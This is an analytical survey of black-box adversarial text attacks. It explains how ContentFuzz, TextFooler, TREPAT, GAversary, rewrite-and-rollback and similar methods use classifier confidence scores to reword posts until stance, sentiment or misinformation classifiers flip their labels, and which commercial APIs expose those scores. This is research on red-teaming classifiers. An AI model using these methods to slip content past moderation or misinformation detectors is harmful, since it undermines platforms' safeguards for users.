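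Saturation preserves the order of the scores, but rounding can erase the differences between them. To three decimal places, the last two scores are both 1.000. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the score becomes exactly 1 once the difference between the logits exceeds about 17. Rounding to two decimals would also hide most shifts as small as 0.0011, the average that Karanam and Bhargav measured for synonym swaps. When many rewrites have the same score, the fuzzer has no more information for choosing among them than a label-only attack has.

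Services sometimes return extreme values. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked an OpenAI model whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of exactly 0.0. Softmax can't produce an exact zero from ordinary logits except by rounding, though the service may compute this probability another way.

A model on a remote server can also return slightly different scores for the same text. One reason is that computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which may change with the other requests the server is processing. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, an OpenAI forum user complains that log-probabilities had become "flaky, quantized, error-prone", but gives no measurements.

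Noise matters more when the improvement is small. If the noise in each score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, a rewrite that truly lowers confidence by 0.005 will appear to raise it about 36% of the time. With a true drop of 0.05, this happens about once in 5,000 comparisons. Averaging four calls per text halves the noise but uses four times as many queries. A fuzzer that always keeps the text with the lowest score will also tend to select texts that scored low by chance, and better rewrites may then appear worse by comparison.

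### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read its logits directly. With a commercial model, the provider decides what to return. According to OpenAI's documentation in late 2026, whether its models return log-probabilities depends on whether they reason, meaning that they write intermediate steps before the final answer. The *Changelog* for 3 September states that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which some models don't offer.

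| Model | Reasoning can be switched off | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes | apparently, with reasoning off |

The last row is an inference, since the guide implies but doesn't state that these three models return log-probabilities when they aren't reasoning. According to a reply in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since o1-preview.

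Even if reasoning models returned label probabilities, these might be a poor measure of uncertainty. The reasoning has often settled the answer by the time the model writes its label, so the label's probability may be close to 1 even if the model was very uncertain at the start. On another run, the model could reason differently and reach a different label with a similar score.

Documented support for log-probabilities does not guarantee a usable score. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting log-probabilities for classification labels with reasoning off, but an empty list after restricting the output to a fixed format. A tester with this problem has to choose between getting scores and preventing answers outside that format. Another developer, in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, found that a model in the GPT-4.1 family sometimes omitted log-probabilities for no apparent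 reason.

Whether Google's models provide log-probabilities may depend on the interface. He et al. used log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But Jiri_Podivin asked about them on Google's developer forum, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, and was told that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply is undated and may no longer hold.

OpenAI now also offers probabilities through its Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to answer questions with a limited set of answers. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced its general release on 22 October. The API can return the probability that a condition is true, a choice from fixed options, or a rating on an ordered scale (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). The probability gives a fuzzer a usable score for any two-label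 task. For choices, one customer reports sending "lower-confidence cases to reviewers", which suggests that choices come with a confidence score too. Willison notes that Jev, an earlier model, offers the same three types of question.

If a provider returns no scores, the tester can fall back on a label-only attack or prompt the model to rate its confidence. Labunets and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, propose estimating the missing log-probabilities through a provider's fine-tuning interface.

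## How does a confidence-guided rewriting loop work, step by step?

ContentFuzz combines a pool of seeds, a language model that rewrites them and a classifier that scores the results. It starts from a single post and stops as soon as a rewrite gets a different stance label.

### What ContentFuzz is for

Social media platforms tend to show people posts they already agree with. He et al. call the result an information cocoon and argue that stance classifiers help create it. If a classifier labels a post as opposing a new tax, the platform may show it mostly to other opponents, so few supporters see it. The writer has no control over the ranking system but can reword the post. ContentFuzz searches for a rewrite that people still read as opposing the tax but that the classifier labels as neutral or in favour.

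We don't know whether the new label would bring new readers, because He and colleagues tested classifiers on public datasets and not on a live platform, where stance is only one of the signals that determine who sees a post. A platform is also unlikely to let users query its classifier, so a writer would need to run ContentFuzz on a substitute. A rewrite that flips the substitute's label may not flip the platform's. He and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use the technique to evade automated moderation.

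### The loop

The user gives ContentFuzz a post and a maximum number of rounds, which He and colleagues set at 300 when they tested the tool's separate parts. The program then works as follows:

1. It puts the original post in the pool and records its confidence score as 1.0.
2. It takes the seed with the lowest confidence score out of the pool.
3. It asks a language model for five rewrites of that seed.
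4. It sends each rewrite to the target classifier. If the label differs from the seed's, the program returns that rewrite and stops.
5. If the label is the same but the score is lower than the seed's, the rewrite joins the pool. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. After all five rewrites, it updates the settings of the language model and goes back to step 2.

If the rounds run out, ContentFuzz returns nothing. The pool is a min-heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest item on top. The published pseudocode doesn't explicitly state that choosing a seed removes it from the pool, but He and colleagues warn that a run can end early because the pool is empty, which couldn't happen if seeds stayed in it.

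Each round takes up to five queries, so a full run of 300 rounds could take 1,500. Liang and colleagues set a limit of 100 queries in their comparison, which would stop ContentFuzz after 20 rounds.

Unlike AFL++, ContentFuzz has only one kind of mutation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, rewrites the text, and He and colleagues switched off its reasoning to save time and money. The prompt includes the topic and the stance of the current text, with instructions to make light edits that preserve the meaning and tone. It doesn't mention the classifier or its score. Because the model isn't instructed to change the classifier's prediction, all the progress comes from which rewrites the program keeps.

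ContentFuzz counts any new label as a success. A post against the tax may end up labeled "neutral" rather than "favor", which might help it reach fewer of the tax's supporters. ContentFuzz also stops at the first rewrite that changes the label, so it never checks whether another of the five would have changed it while staying closer to the original.

An invented run shows how the pool changes. Suppose the classifier labels a post "favor" with a true confidence score of 0.93.

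| Round | Seed chosen | Scores of its rewrites | Pool after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original, recorded as 1.00 | 0.90, 0.74, 0.95, 0.81, 0.88 | 0.74, 0.81, 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.77, 0.75, 0.80, 0.76, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.62, 0.83, 0.78 | 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.58, flip | the run ends |

The program finds a flip after 18 queries. In round 2, it discards a rewrite that scored 0.75 because the seed scored 0.74, even though 0.75 is lower than every score left in the pool. It then works with a seed that scored 0.81. The pool also still holds a rewrite that scored 0.95, which is worse than the original's true score. The program added that rewrite only because it had recorded the original's score as 1.00.

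The table also shows the order of the search. ContentFuzz always chooses the lowest-scoring text in the pool as the seed, and it adds a rewrite to the pool only if the rewrite scores lower than that seed. New rewrites therefore always go to the front. ContentFuzz follows one line of rewrites while the score keeps falling, and when a seed produces no lower-scoring rewrite, it returns to the lowest-scoring text left in the pool.

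### A two-round example

He and colleagues illustrate the loop with a short tweet from a dataset. The classifier has to identify the writer's stance on atheism. In the tweet, the writer looks forward to human extinction and thinks people deserve it.

| Round | How the post describes waiting for extinction | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "with eager anticipation" | against | 1.0000 |
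| 1 | "eagerly await" | against | 0.4582 |
| 2 | "cannot wait for" | favor | 0.4496 |

The first rewrite also joins two sentences and replaces "We deserve nothing less" with "It's what we deserve". The second changes only the phrase in the table. The run needed between 6 and 10 queries, depending on which of the second round's rewrites caused the flip.

The pseudocode assigns a score of 1.0000 to every original post, so the 1.0000 in the table may not be a measurement. The classifier may have been much less certain, in which case the first rewrite could have lowered confidence by far less than the table suggests.

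The last two scores, 0.4582 and 0.4496, belong to different labels, so the change between them isn't a small drop in confidence either. After the second rewrite, "favor" has a probability of 0.4496, which leaves 0.5504 for "against" and "neutral" together. Neither of those can be higher than 0.4496, because "favor" is the predicted label. The probability of "against" must therefore be between 0.1008 and 0.4496, but the published scores don't give the exact value.

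None of the three versions mentions atheism, so a human reader would struggle to say which label is right. The example shows that small changes in wording can change the classifier's answer, but it is less convincing as a case where a clearly correct label became a clearly wrong one.

### Choosing a temperature

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model divides its logits by the temperature before it applies softmax. If three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the most likely one has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1.0. Its probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and drops to 0.51 at a temperature of 2.0. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

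Rewrites generated at a low temperature are cautious and similar to each other. Raising the temperature produces more unusual wording but also more errors, and the gain in variety can be small. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026), which used language models to produce deliberately altered versions of control-system designs, higher temperatures made the versions only marginally more varied, while the share that compiled fell to as low as 70%.

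The best temperature may differ between topics and platforms, so He and colleagues let the program adjust it. ContentFuzz has 21 temperatures to choose from: 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 2.0. Each has an energy *E*, which starts at 1. In every round, the program draws a temperature *t* with probability

P(*t*) = *E*ₜ / Σ *E*ₜ′

where the sum runs over all 21 temperatures. If *s* of the *N* rewrites score lower than their seed, the program updates the energy of the temperature it used:

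*E*ₜ ← *E*ₜ + *s* / *N*

At the start, the program has a 1/21 chance, or 4.8%, of drawing each of the 21 temperatures. If it draws 0.7 and three of the five rewrites lower the score, the energy of 0.7 rises from 1 to 1.6. In the next round, the chance of drawing 0.7 is 1.6/21.6, or 7.4%, and the chance of drawing each other temperature drops to 4.6%.

The term "energy" comes from software fuzzing, but there it usually describes a seed. In The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a seed's energy is the likelihood that the fuzzer will choose it, and a power schedule divides the fuzzer's time among the seeds. Software fuzzers can also adapt how they mutate an input. *LLAMA* (2025) presents a fuzzer for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that more often uses the kinds of mutation that have worked well before, much as ContentFuzz does with temperatures.

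In a short run, ContentFuzz learns little about which temperatures work. In He and colleagues' tests on English tweets, the median successful run took two rounds, which allows only one update before the last draw. That update contains almost no information, because the program records the original's score as 1.0, so nearly every first-round rewrite that keeps the label counts as an improvement. The first temperature drawn gains close to a full point of energy, and its chance of being drawn again rises to about 2/22, or 9.1%, whether or not it works well for the post.

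The program learns more over longer runs, but slowly. If one temperature lowers the score with 60% of its rewrites and the other 20 do so with 20% of theirs, a rough calculation puts the average chance of drawing the best temperature at about 7% after 20 rounds and about 30% after 300. Early luck also has a lasting effect, because the rule adds up a temperature's successes without dividing by the number of times the program has tried it. A temperature that does well early gets more draws, and therefore more energy, even if several others would have worked equally well.

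The rule would be more useful if the energies carried over from one post to the next, because the program could then learn from hundreds of posts. He and colleagues don't say whether the energies carry over. Their pseudocode adds a post to the pool at the start of each run but doesn't set the energies, which fits either design. If the energies carry over, the result for one post depends on which posts came before it. If they reset to 1 each time, most runs draw almost evenly from the whole range.

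In the second case, any benefit would come mainly from varying the temperature. He and colleagues compared their rule with a fixed temperature of 1.0 but not with picking uniformly at random from the 21 temperatures, so their results don't show how much the learning adds.

The rule also rewards any drop in confidence, whatever the cause. If a high temperature garbles the post and this lowers the classifier's confidence, that temperature gains energy. Only the mutator's instructions discourage such garbling.

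### Other ways to choose the next seed

He and colleagues also tried three other scheduling rules. First-in-first-out takes the seed that has been in the pool longest. Random choice gives every seed the same chance. Weighted choice is also random but favours seeds with low confidence scores:

P(*s*) = (1 / Conf(*s*)) / Σ (1 / Conf(*s′*))

Here *s* is a seed and the sum runs over all seeds in the pool. The table shows the four rules applied to the six seeds in the pool after round 3 of the invented run.

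| Rule | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted | 21.2% | 18.7% | 16.8% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| Random | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| First-in-first-out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Weighted choice is close to uniform random choice. With three labels, scores lie between one third and 1, so no seed can be more than three times as likely to be chosen as another. The difference is much smaller among seeds with scores between 0.6 and 1.

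A first-in-first-out queue searches broadly, working through all the accepted rewrites of the original before any rewrites of those rewrites. If every rewrite lowered the score, ContentFuzz would need 31 rounds with this queue before it could start on a text three rewrites away from the original. With the min-heap, it could start on one in round 4.

That speed is an advantage if the seed with the lowest score is the best starting point. If that seed never leads to a successful rewrite, the rounds spent on it and its descendants are wasted, and a scheduler with some randomness may reach a better seed sooner. He and colleagues chose the min-heap because it had the highest success rate in their comparison, though weighted choice came very close.

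### Empty pools and local minima

Each round removes one seed from the pool and adds between zero and five. If each of the five rewrites has a probability *p* of scoring lower than its seed, the pool grows on average only when *p* is greater than 1/5. As the scores fall, further improvements are likely to become rarer, and the pool may shrink until it is empty.

He and colleagues ask for five rewrites per round partly to prevent this. With only one, the pool could never hold more than one seed, and a single failure would end the run. If *p* is 0.3, one rewrite fails 70% of the time, but five independent rewrites all fail only 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. But rewrites of the same text by the same model tend to resemble each other, so all five will probably fail more often than that. At temperature 0, the model may write almost the same text five times.

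Saturated scores can end the run after one round. If the scores of the original and all the first rewrites round to exactly 1.0, no rewrite scores lower than the original, so the pool is empty.

A more common problem is a local minimum, a text whose rewrites all score higher even though a flip may be only a few edits away. The seed at 0.74 in the invented run behaved like one. ContentFuzz never accepts a rewrite that scores higher than its seed, so it can't pass through a slightly worse text to reach a better one. It can only go back to another seed. All the seeds descend from the same post and may share most of its wording, so the others may lead to the same dead end.

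The mutator can make this worse by repeating itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then paraphrase their own output, for 15 rounds in all. The models soon began to alternate between two groups of similar sentences, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. Wang and colleagues measured this with

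τ = 1 − (1 / (*M* − 2)) × Σ *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂), summed from *i* = 3 to *M*

where *M* is the number of rounds, *T*ᵢ is the paraphrase from round *i*, and *d* is the edit distance between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that the model switches back and forth between exactly two texts. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

Raising the temperature made successive paraphrases differ more but didn't break the cycle, and raising it further produced nonsense. Alternating between several models didn't help much either. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, whereas swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

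In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied sentences over 50 rounds of rewriting. When models always chose the most likely token, they quickly fell into short loops. One kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling delayed the repeats. Longer sentences generally led to more distinct versions, although the correlation ranged from −0.17 to 0.64 depending on the model and the texts. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word, though single sentences within them did. A short tweet may therefore run out of new rewrites sooner than a long article.

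Language models also tend to repeat themselves when they mutate program code. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models change small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional mutator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, showed no comparable convergence. The programs were written in a very small language, so they had far fewer possible forms than English text does.

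In ContentFuzz, such repetition wastes queries but can't make the program loop forever. If the mutator turns a seed back into the text it came from, the program rejects that text because it has a higher score than the seed. In the first round, however, an unchanged copy of the original can join the pool because its true score is below 1.0. Selecting by score may also weaken the cycles. Wang and colleagues normally continued with the most likely of ten paraphrases, which favours familiar wording, and they found less repetition when they picked one at random.

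The pseudocode doesn't check for duplicates, so two identical rewrites can both join the pool and both count as successes when the loop sets the temperature. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) describes a method for testing security software that compares each new variant with all the earlier ones. After five duplicates in a row, the method applies one more mutation at a time to reach less familiar variants. ContentFuzz could respond to a run of duplicates by raising the temperature or moving on to another seed.

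### Drift

Each rewrite in ContentFuzz starts from the current seed, and the mutator doesn't receive the original post again. The text may therefore drift far from the original even if each rewrite stays close to its seed. If the first rewrite drops a qualification, later ones can restore it only by chance. The mutator also receives the topic and the stance, which may help preserve the post's general position but not its details.

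*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) shows how detail can disappear this way. A language model rephrased medical notes five times, each time working from its previous version. Classifiers trained on the rephrased notes still predicted about as well whether a patient would return to hospital, but got steadily worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes. A post could likewise keep its stance but lose the writer's reasons for it.

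The model's instructions also affect how far it drifts. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), language models that repeatedly revised their own work under vague instructions first settled on a plausible answer, then drifted away from it and got stuck. ContentFuzz gives its mutator much stricter instructions, so it may drift more slowly.

ContentFuzz also has a source of drift that ordinary paraphrasing lacks, because it selects rewrites by their confidence scores. Suppose a post says that the council must close Main Street to cars. One rewrite says the council should close it, and the next says the council should think about closing it. A good classifier should become less confident in "favor" at each step because the support is getting weaker, and ContentFuzz would keep both rewrites because the confidence dropped. If a later version only mentions that the council is discussing the street,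 "neutral" is the correct label, but the program still reports a success.

The loop does not check for this. He and colleagues compared rewrites with the originals only after the runs had ended, so their measurements could not stop a bad rewrite from becoming a seed. The number of rounds also doesn't reliably show how far a text may have drifted. In the invented run, the flip came in round 4 but was only three rewrites away from the original, because no rewrite from round 2 led to it. A flip in round 50 could also be three rewrites away if most of the earlier seeds did not lead to it.

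One way to limit drift is to start every rewrite from the original, as the method for testing security software does. But this gives up the loop's main advantage, that each rewrite can build on earlier progress, so the mutator would have to make all the necessary changes in one step. Another option is to keep building on seeds but compare each rewrite with the original post before adding it to the pool, and reject any whose meaning has changed too much. This requires an automatic test of meaning that is reliable enough to run on every rewrite.

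## How do other score-based attacks search?

For years before ContentFuzz, researchers used confidence scores to search for misclassified texts. Most of their attacks replace single words, while some recent ones use phrases or sentences from a language model. The attacks all use nearly the same signal, so they differ mainly in what they change, how many versions they keep, and how they choose the next change.

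### Ranking words by importance

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that later studies often use as a baseline. TextFooler starts by finding the words that the classifier relies on most. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the original label falls:

I(*w*ᵢ) = F_Y(*X*) − F_Y(*X* without *w*ᵢ)

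Here *X* is the text, *w*ᵢ is its *i*-th word, and F_Y is the probability of the original label. If deleting the word changes the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's probability. Suppose the classifier gives the soup review a score of 0.83 for "positive". If deleting "kinder" lowers the score to 0.60 and deleting "soup" lowers it to 0.82, "kinder" has an importance of 0.23 and "soup" has an importance of 0.01. TextFooler would try to replace "kinder" first.

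For each word in the ranking, except very common ones like "the", TextFooler looks up to 50 near-synonyms. It drops any that are a different part of speech or change the sentence too much by an automatic similarity measure, then tries each of the others in the text and sends the result to the classifier. If any versions flip the label, TextFooler returns the one of those most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word.

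*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes the same first step in BERT-Attack, a method from 2020. BERT-Attack gets its replacements differently, by using BERT to predict which words would fit the context.

For a text of 100 words, the ranking takes 101 queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. That exceeds the limit of 100 in Liang and colleagues' comparison before the attack has tried a single replacement. If it then has to change ten words and each has ten usable synonyms, it needs another 100 queries. The actual number of queries tends to be higher. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues measured an average of 357 queries for news items of 43 words and 827 for reviews of 152 words. Interpolating linearly between these gives about 600 queries for 100 words, a rough estimate because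 the texts differ in more than length.

### Cheaper ways to find the important words

In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) tried to reduce the number of queries this ranking needs. They built on BinarySelect, which tests removing each half of the text and continues in the half whose removal lowers confidence more. Their Hybrid Select can split the text into more than two parts and switches to testing single words once a part is short enough, usually 10% of the text.

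With three parts, the search narrows a 100-word text to about 33 words after three queries, 11 after six and 4 after nine. Testing those four words brings the total to 13 queries, instead of the 100 needed to test every word. This finds only one important word, so the attack has to resume the search for each further word it needs.

A sentence-level version of Hybrid Select first picks the most influential sentence. Dynamic Select instead chooses the number of parts based on the text's length, using whichever number needed the fewest queries on a separate set of texts. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack on IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words. Both hybrid versions in the table used three parts.

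| Target classifier | Ranking every word | Hybrid | Sentence-level hybrid | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 | 392 | 362 | 456 |
| DeBERTa | 303 | 302 | 302 | 384 |
| GPT-2 | 593 | 475 | 443 | 552 |
| GPT-Neo | 462 | 457 | 445 | 553 |
| T5 | 412 | 392 | 368 | 429 |
| Llama 3 | 430 | 427 | 454 | 497 |

Belde and colleagues report query savings of up to 25.82%, with a drop from 484 to 362 as an example. The 484 is the count for BinarySelect, and compared with ranking every word, the same attack saves about 15%. The sentence-level version saves 25% on GPT-2 but almost nothing on DeBERTa, and it increases the query count on Llama 3. Dynamic Select alone needs more queries than the full ranking on five of the six classifiers. The hybrids' success rates stayed close to those of the full ranking, except on GPT-2, where they were higher.

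There are fewer queries to save on short texts. On single-sentence reviews, Hybrid Select reduced the average for DistilBERT from 50 queries to 38. Possible savings are limited even on long texts, because only about half of the 425 queries for a 215-word review are used to rank its words, and the rest are used to try replacements.

### Comparing searches fairly

New attacks often combine a new search with a new set of allowed replacements, so a higher success rate may come from either. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) changed only the search and kept the replacements and similarity checks fixed. Every search used the same score, 1 minus the probability of the correct label.

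If a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible replacements, the number of altered versions is

(*T* + 1)^*W* − 1

A ten-word sentence with five replacements per word already has about 60 million. No attack can try them all, so each search explores a small part of them:

- **Greedy search** tries every replacement of every word, keeps the single best change, and repeats.
- **Beam search** does the same but keeps the best *b* versions after each step. The number *b* is the beam width.
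- **Genetic search** keeps a population of versions, combines good ones and makes random changes.
- **Particle swarm search** also keeps a population, but moves its members towards the best versions found so far.

Suppose a 100-word text has five possible replacements for each word, and its label flips after ten changes. Ranking words by deletion then needs about 150 queries, greedy search about 4,800, and beam search with a width of 8 about 35,000. Greedy and beam search need many more queries because they test replacements for every unchanged word at each step.

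The table shows results against BERT on 500 short film reviews. HowNet is a database of word meanings. The embedding neighbours are words with similar numerical representations, and these words had to pass an extra similarity check.

| Search | HowNet: success | Queries | Embedding neighbours: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 48.8% | 49 | 17.6% | 12 |
| Ranking by deletion | 53.6% | 59 | 17.0% | 29 |
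| Greedy | 78.6% | 214 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Beam, width 8 | 81.2% | 632 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic | 80.0% | 1,670 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

The allowed replacements mattered more than the search. Beam search succeeded on 81.2% of reviews with one set of replacements and 21.8% with the other, a wider gap than between any two searches with the same set. Ranking the words also helped less than the queries it uses might suggest. On these reviews, it beat a random order by about five percentage points with HowNet and did no better with the embedding neighbours. It helped more on longer reviews from Yelp, raising success with HowNet from 72.3% to 91.9%.

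Yoo and colleagues found that genetic search beat beam search with a width of 8 in only one of 15 comparisons. They recommend ranking for long texts or tight budgets, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise.

### Evolving a population

Unlike greedy and beam search, genetic search can combine two versions of a text, a step called crossover. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two ways to do this. One picks each word at random from either version, and the other cuts both versions at a point and joins a piece of each. If one version of the soup review has replaced "staff" with "waiters" and another has replaced "kinder" with "nicer", the combined version can have both changes.

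*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a recent evolutionary attack. It stores each member of its population as a list of word replacements. For two labels, a member's fitness depends on the gap between the classifier's scores for them, much like the margin. Members close to a flip are more likely to become parents, and each child inherits each parent's replacements with probability one half. GAversary then picks a word at random, finds words that fit the context, and uses the one that moves the classifier furthest towards an error. It stops at the first flip or after a fixed number of generations.

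Singh and colleagues report the classifiers' accuracy before and after the attack. The success rates below are the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. BAE, the comparison method, uses BERT to suggest replacements and insertions.

| Dataset and target classifier | GAversary: success | Queries | BAE: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, WordCNN | 92.4% | 92 | 64.1% | 59 |
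| Film reviews, WordLSTM | 91.0% | 89 | 68.0% | 57 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 76.8% | 133 | 56.7% | 63 |
| News topics, WordCNN | 37.9% | 204 | 19.3% | 114 |
| News topics, WordLSTM | 32.2% | 205 | 19.8% | 116 |
| News topics, BERT | 23.1% | 218 | 14.3% | 123 |

GAversary does better in every test, but it isn't clear how much of this is due to the genetic search. It puts no limits on part of speech or similarity, and on the film reviews it changed about 21% of the words, compared with 12–14% for BAE. Looser rules give any search more acceptable texts to find, which is the problem Yoo and colleagues warned about.

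GAversary's query counts also look low, such as 133 on a dataset of film reviews. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. Each starting member gets five replacements, and GAversary compares several candidates for each, so setting up even 20 members should take more than 100 queries. The genetic search that Yoo and colleagues tested against BERT took between 516 and 1,670 queries on the same dataset. Singh and colleagues don't explain why GAversary needs so few.

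### Splitting up a language model's rewrites

TREPAT, by Przybyła and colleagues, combines rephrasing by a language model with a search over small changes. It splits a long text into fragments and has the model rephrase each one, then compares each rephrasing with the original and extracts the separate changes. In their example, a rephrased sentence about food prices yields three changes: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease".

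Those three changes can be combined in seven ways. TREPAT explores such combinations with beam search, keeping the five versions that most lower the probability of the original label. If it runs out of changes, it has the model rephrase the best version so far. A simpler variant skips the splitting and tests the rephrasings as they are.

Przybyła and colleagues tested both on classifiers that detect different kinds of misinformation. They allowed only 50 queries per text because social media platforms are thought to limit users to between 10 and 100 posts a day. The table gives the share of texts for which each method changed a BERT classifier's label.

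| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random order | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0.0% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it used all 50 queries to rank words. Replacing the ranking with a random order let it find some flips. For fact-checking, the ranking took up most of the queries, but dropping it cut the success rate almost in half.

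Whole rephrasings flipped more labels than a search over the separate changes within them, but they were less similar to the original texts. On the propaganda texts, their average similarity on an automatic measure was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the search. With 250 queries allowed, TREPAT no longer did better than another beam search that replaces single words.

The search needs a score such as "27% credible", but a platform would normally show only whether it rejected a post. Przybyła and colleagues chose this requirement so that platforms could use the method to test their own classifiers but outsiders could not easily use it against them.

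### Searching for good text as well as a flip

The attacks so far mostly use confidence to choose among rewrites and treat quality as a separate check, if they check it at all. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, put fluency, similarity and misclassification into a single score. Their method, rewrite and rollback, repeatedly replaces three consecutive words with two to four words that BERT suggests, and evaluates the result with

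C(*u*) = 5 × min(1 − ppl(*u*)/ppl(*x*), 0) + 20 × min(sim(*u*, *x*) − 0.95, 0) + 2 × min(log *p*′ − log *p*, 0)

Here *x* is the original and *u* is the rewrite. Perplexity, ppl, measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a higher value usually means less fluent writing. Similarity in meaning is measured by sim, *p* is the probability of the correct label, and *p*′ is the highest probability of any other label. Each of the three parts is zero if the rewrite meets that part's goal and negative otherwise.

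If a change raises the combined score, the method accepts it. If the score falls, the method may still accept the change, with probability

exp(C(new) − C(old))

Suppose a change raises the probability of the correct label from 0.80 to 0.82 in a two-label task and leaves the other two parts of the combined score at zero. The combined score falls by 0.26, and the method has a 77% chance of accepting the change. ContentFuzz would always reject it. Accepting some worse rewrites helps the search escape local maxima, where every small change would lower the combined score. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this worked better than accepting only improvements.

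After every ten rewriting steps, the rollback step restores original words in texts whose label has already flipped, wherever this doesn't undo the flip. This removes changes that are no longer necessary. Rolling back regularly worked better than doing it once at the end, because later rewrites could repair any awkward grammar it left.

Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, rewrite and rollback succeeded on 63.4% of texts. TextFooler succeeded on 26.0%, and CLARE, which uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words, on 48.4%. Only rewrites with a similarity above 0.95 counted. This requirement explains much of why TextFooler did worse than in its original results, which work out to a success rate of 87% for BERT on the same kind of reviews, but with an average similarity of only 0.65. The test somewhat favours rewrite and rollback, because that method's own score uses the same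 threshold.

The method also takes a lot of computation. It works on 50 copies of each text for up to 200 steps, which could mean 10,000 queries before any rollback. Xu and colleagues don't report query counts, but they give a running time of 15.8 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 seconds for TextFooler.

Roa, Mahbub and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Stealth*, found a similar trade-off with an attack that adds text to a review instead of changing the existing words. A language model suggests each next token, and a beam search scores each candidate on the classifier's error and how natural the added text is. When naturalness counted for a tenth of the score, the attack flipped 8.0% of positive and 20.4% of negative short film reviews. Removing naturalness from the score raised the rates to 17.6% and 41.4% but made the additions less fluent.

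### Adapting to the target without a score

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that resemble ContentFuzz but don't use confidence scores. In Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec), one language model explains why the target might have chosen its label. A second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth rates how similar the result is to the original. If the label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, the models receive that feedback and try again, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor (StaDec) leaves out the first two models and gives the rewriting model fixed instructions.

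In both attacks, the target returns only a label, so the models have to judge their progress by their own reasoning. The results therefore don't show how useful confidence scores are for guiding a search.

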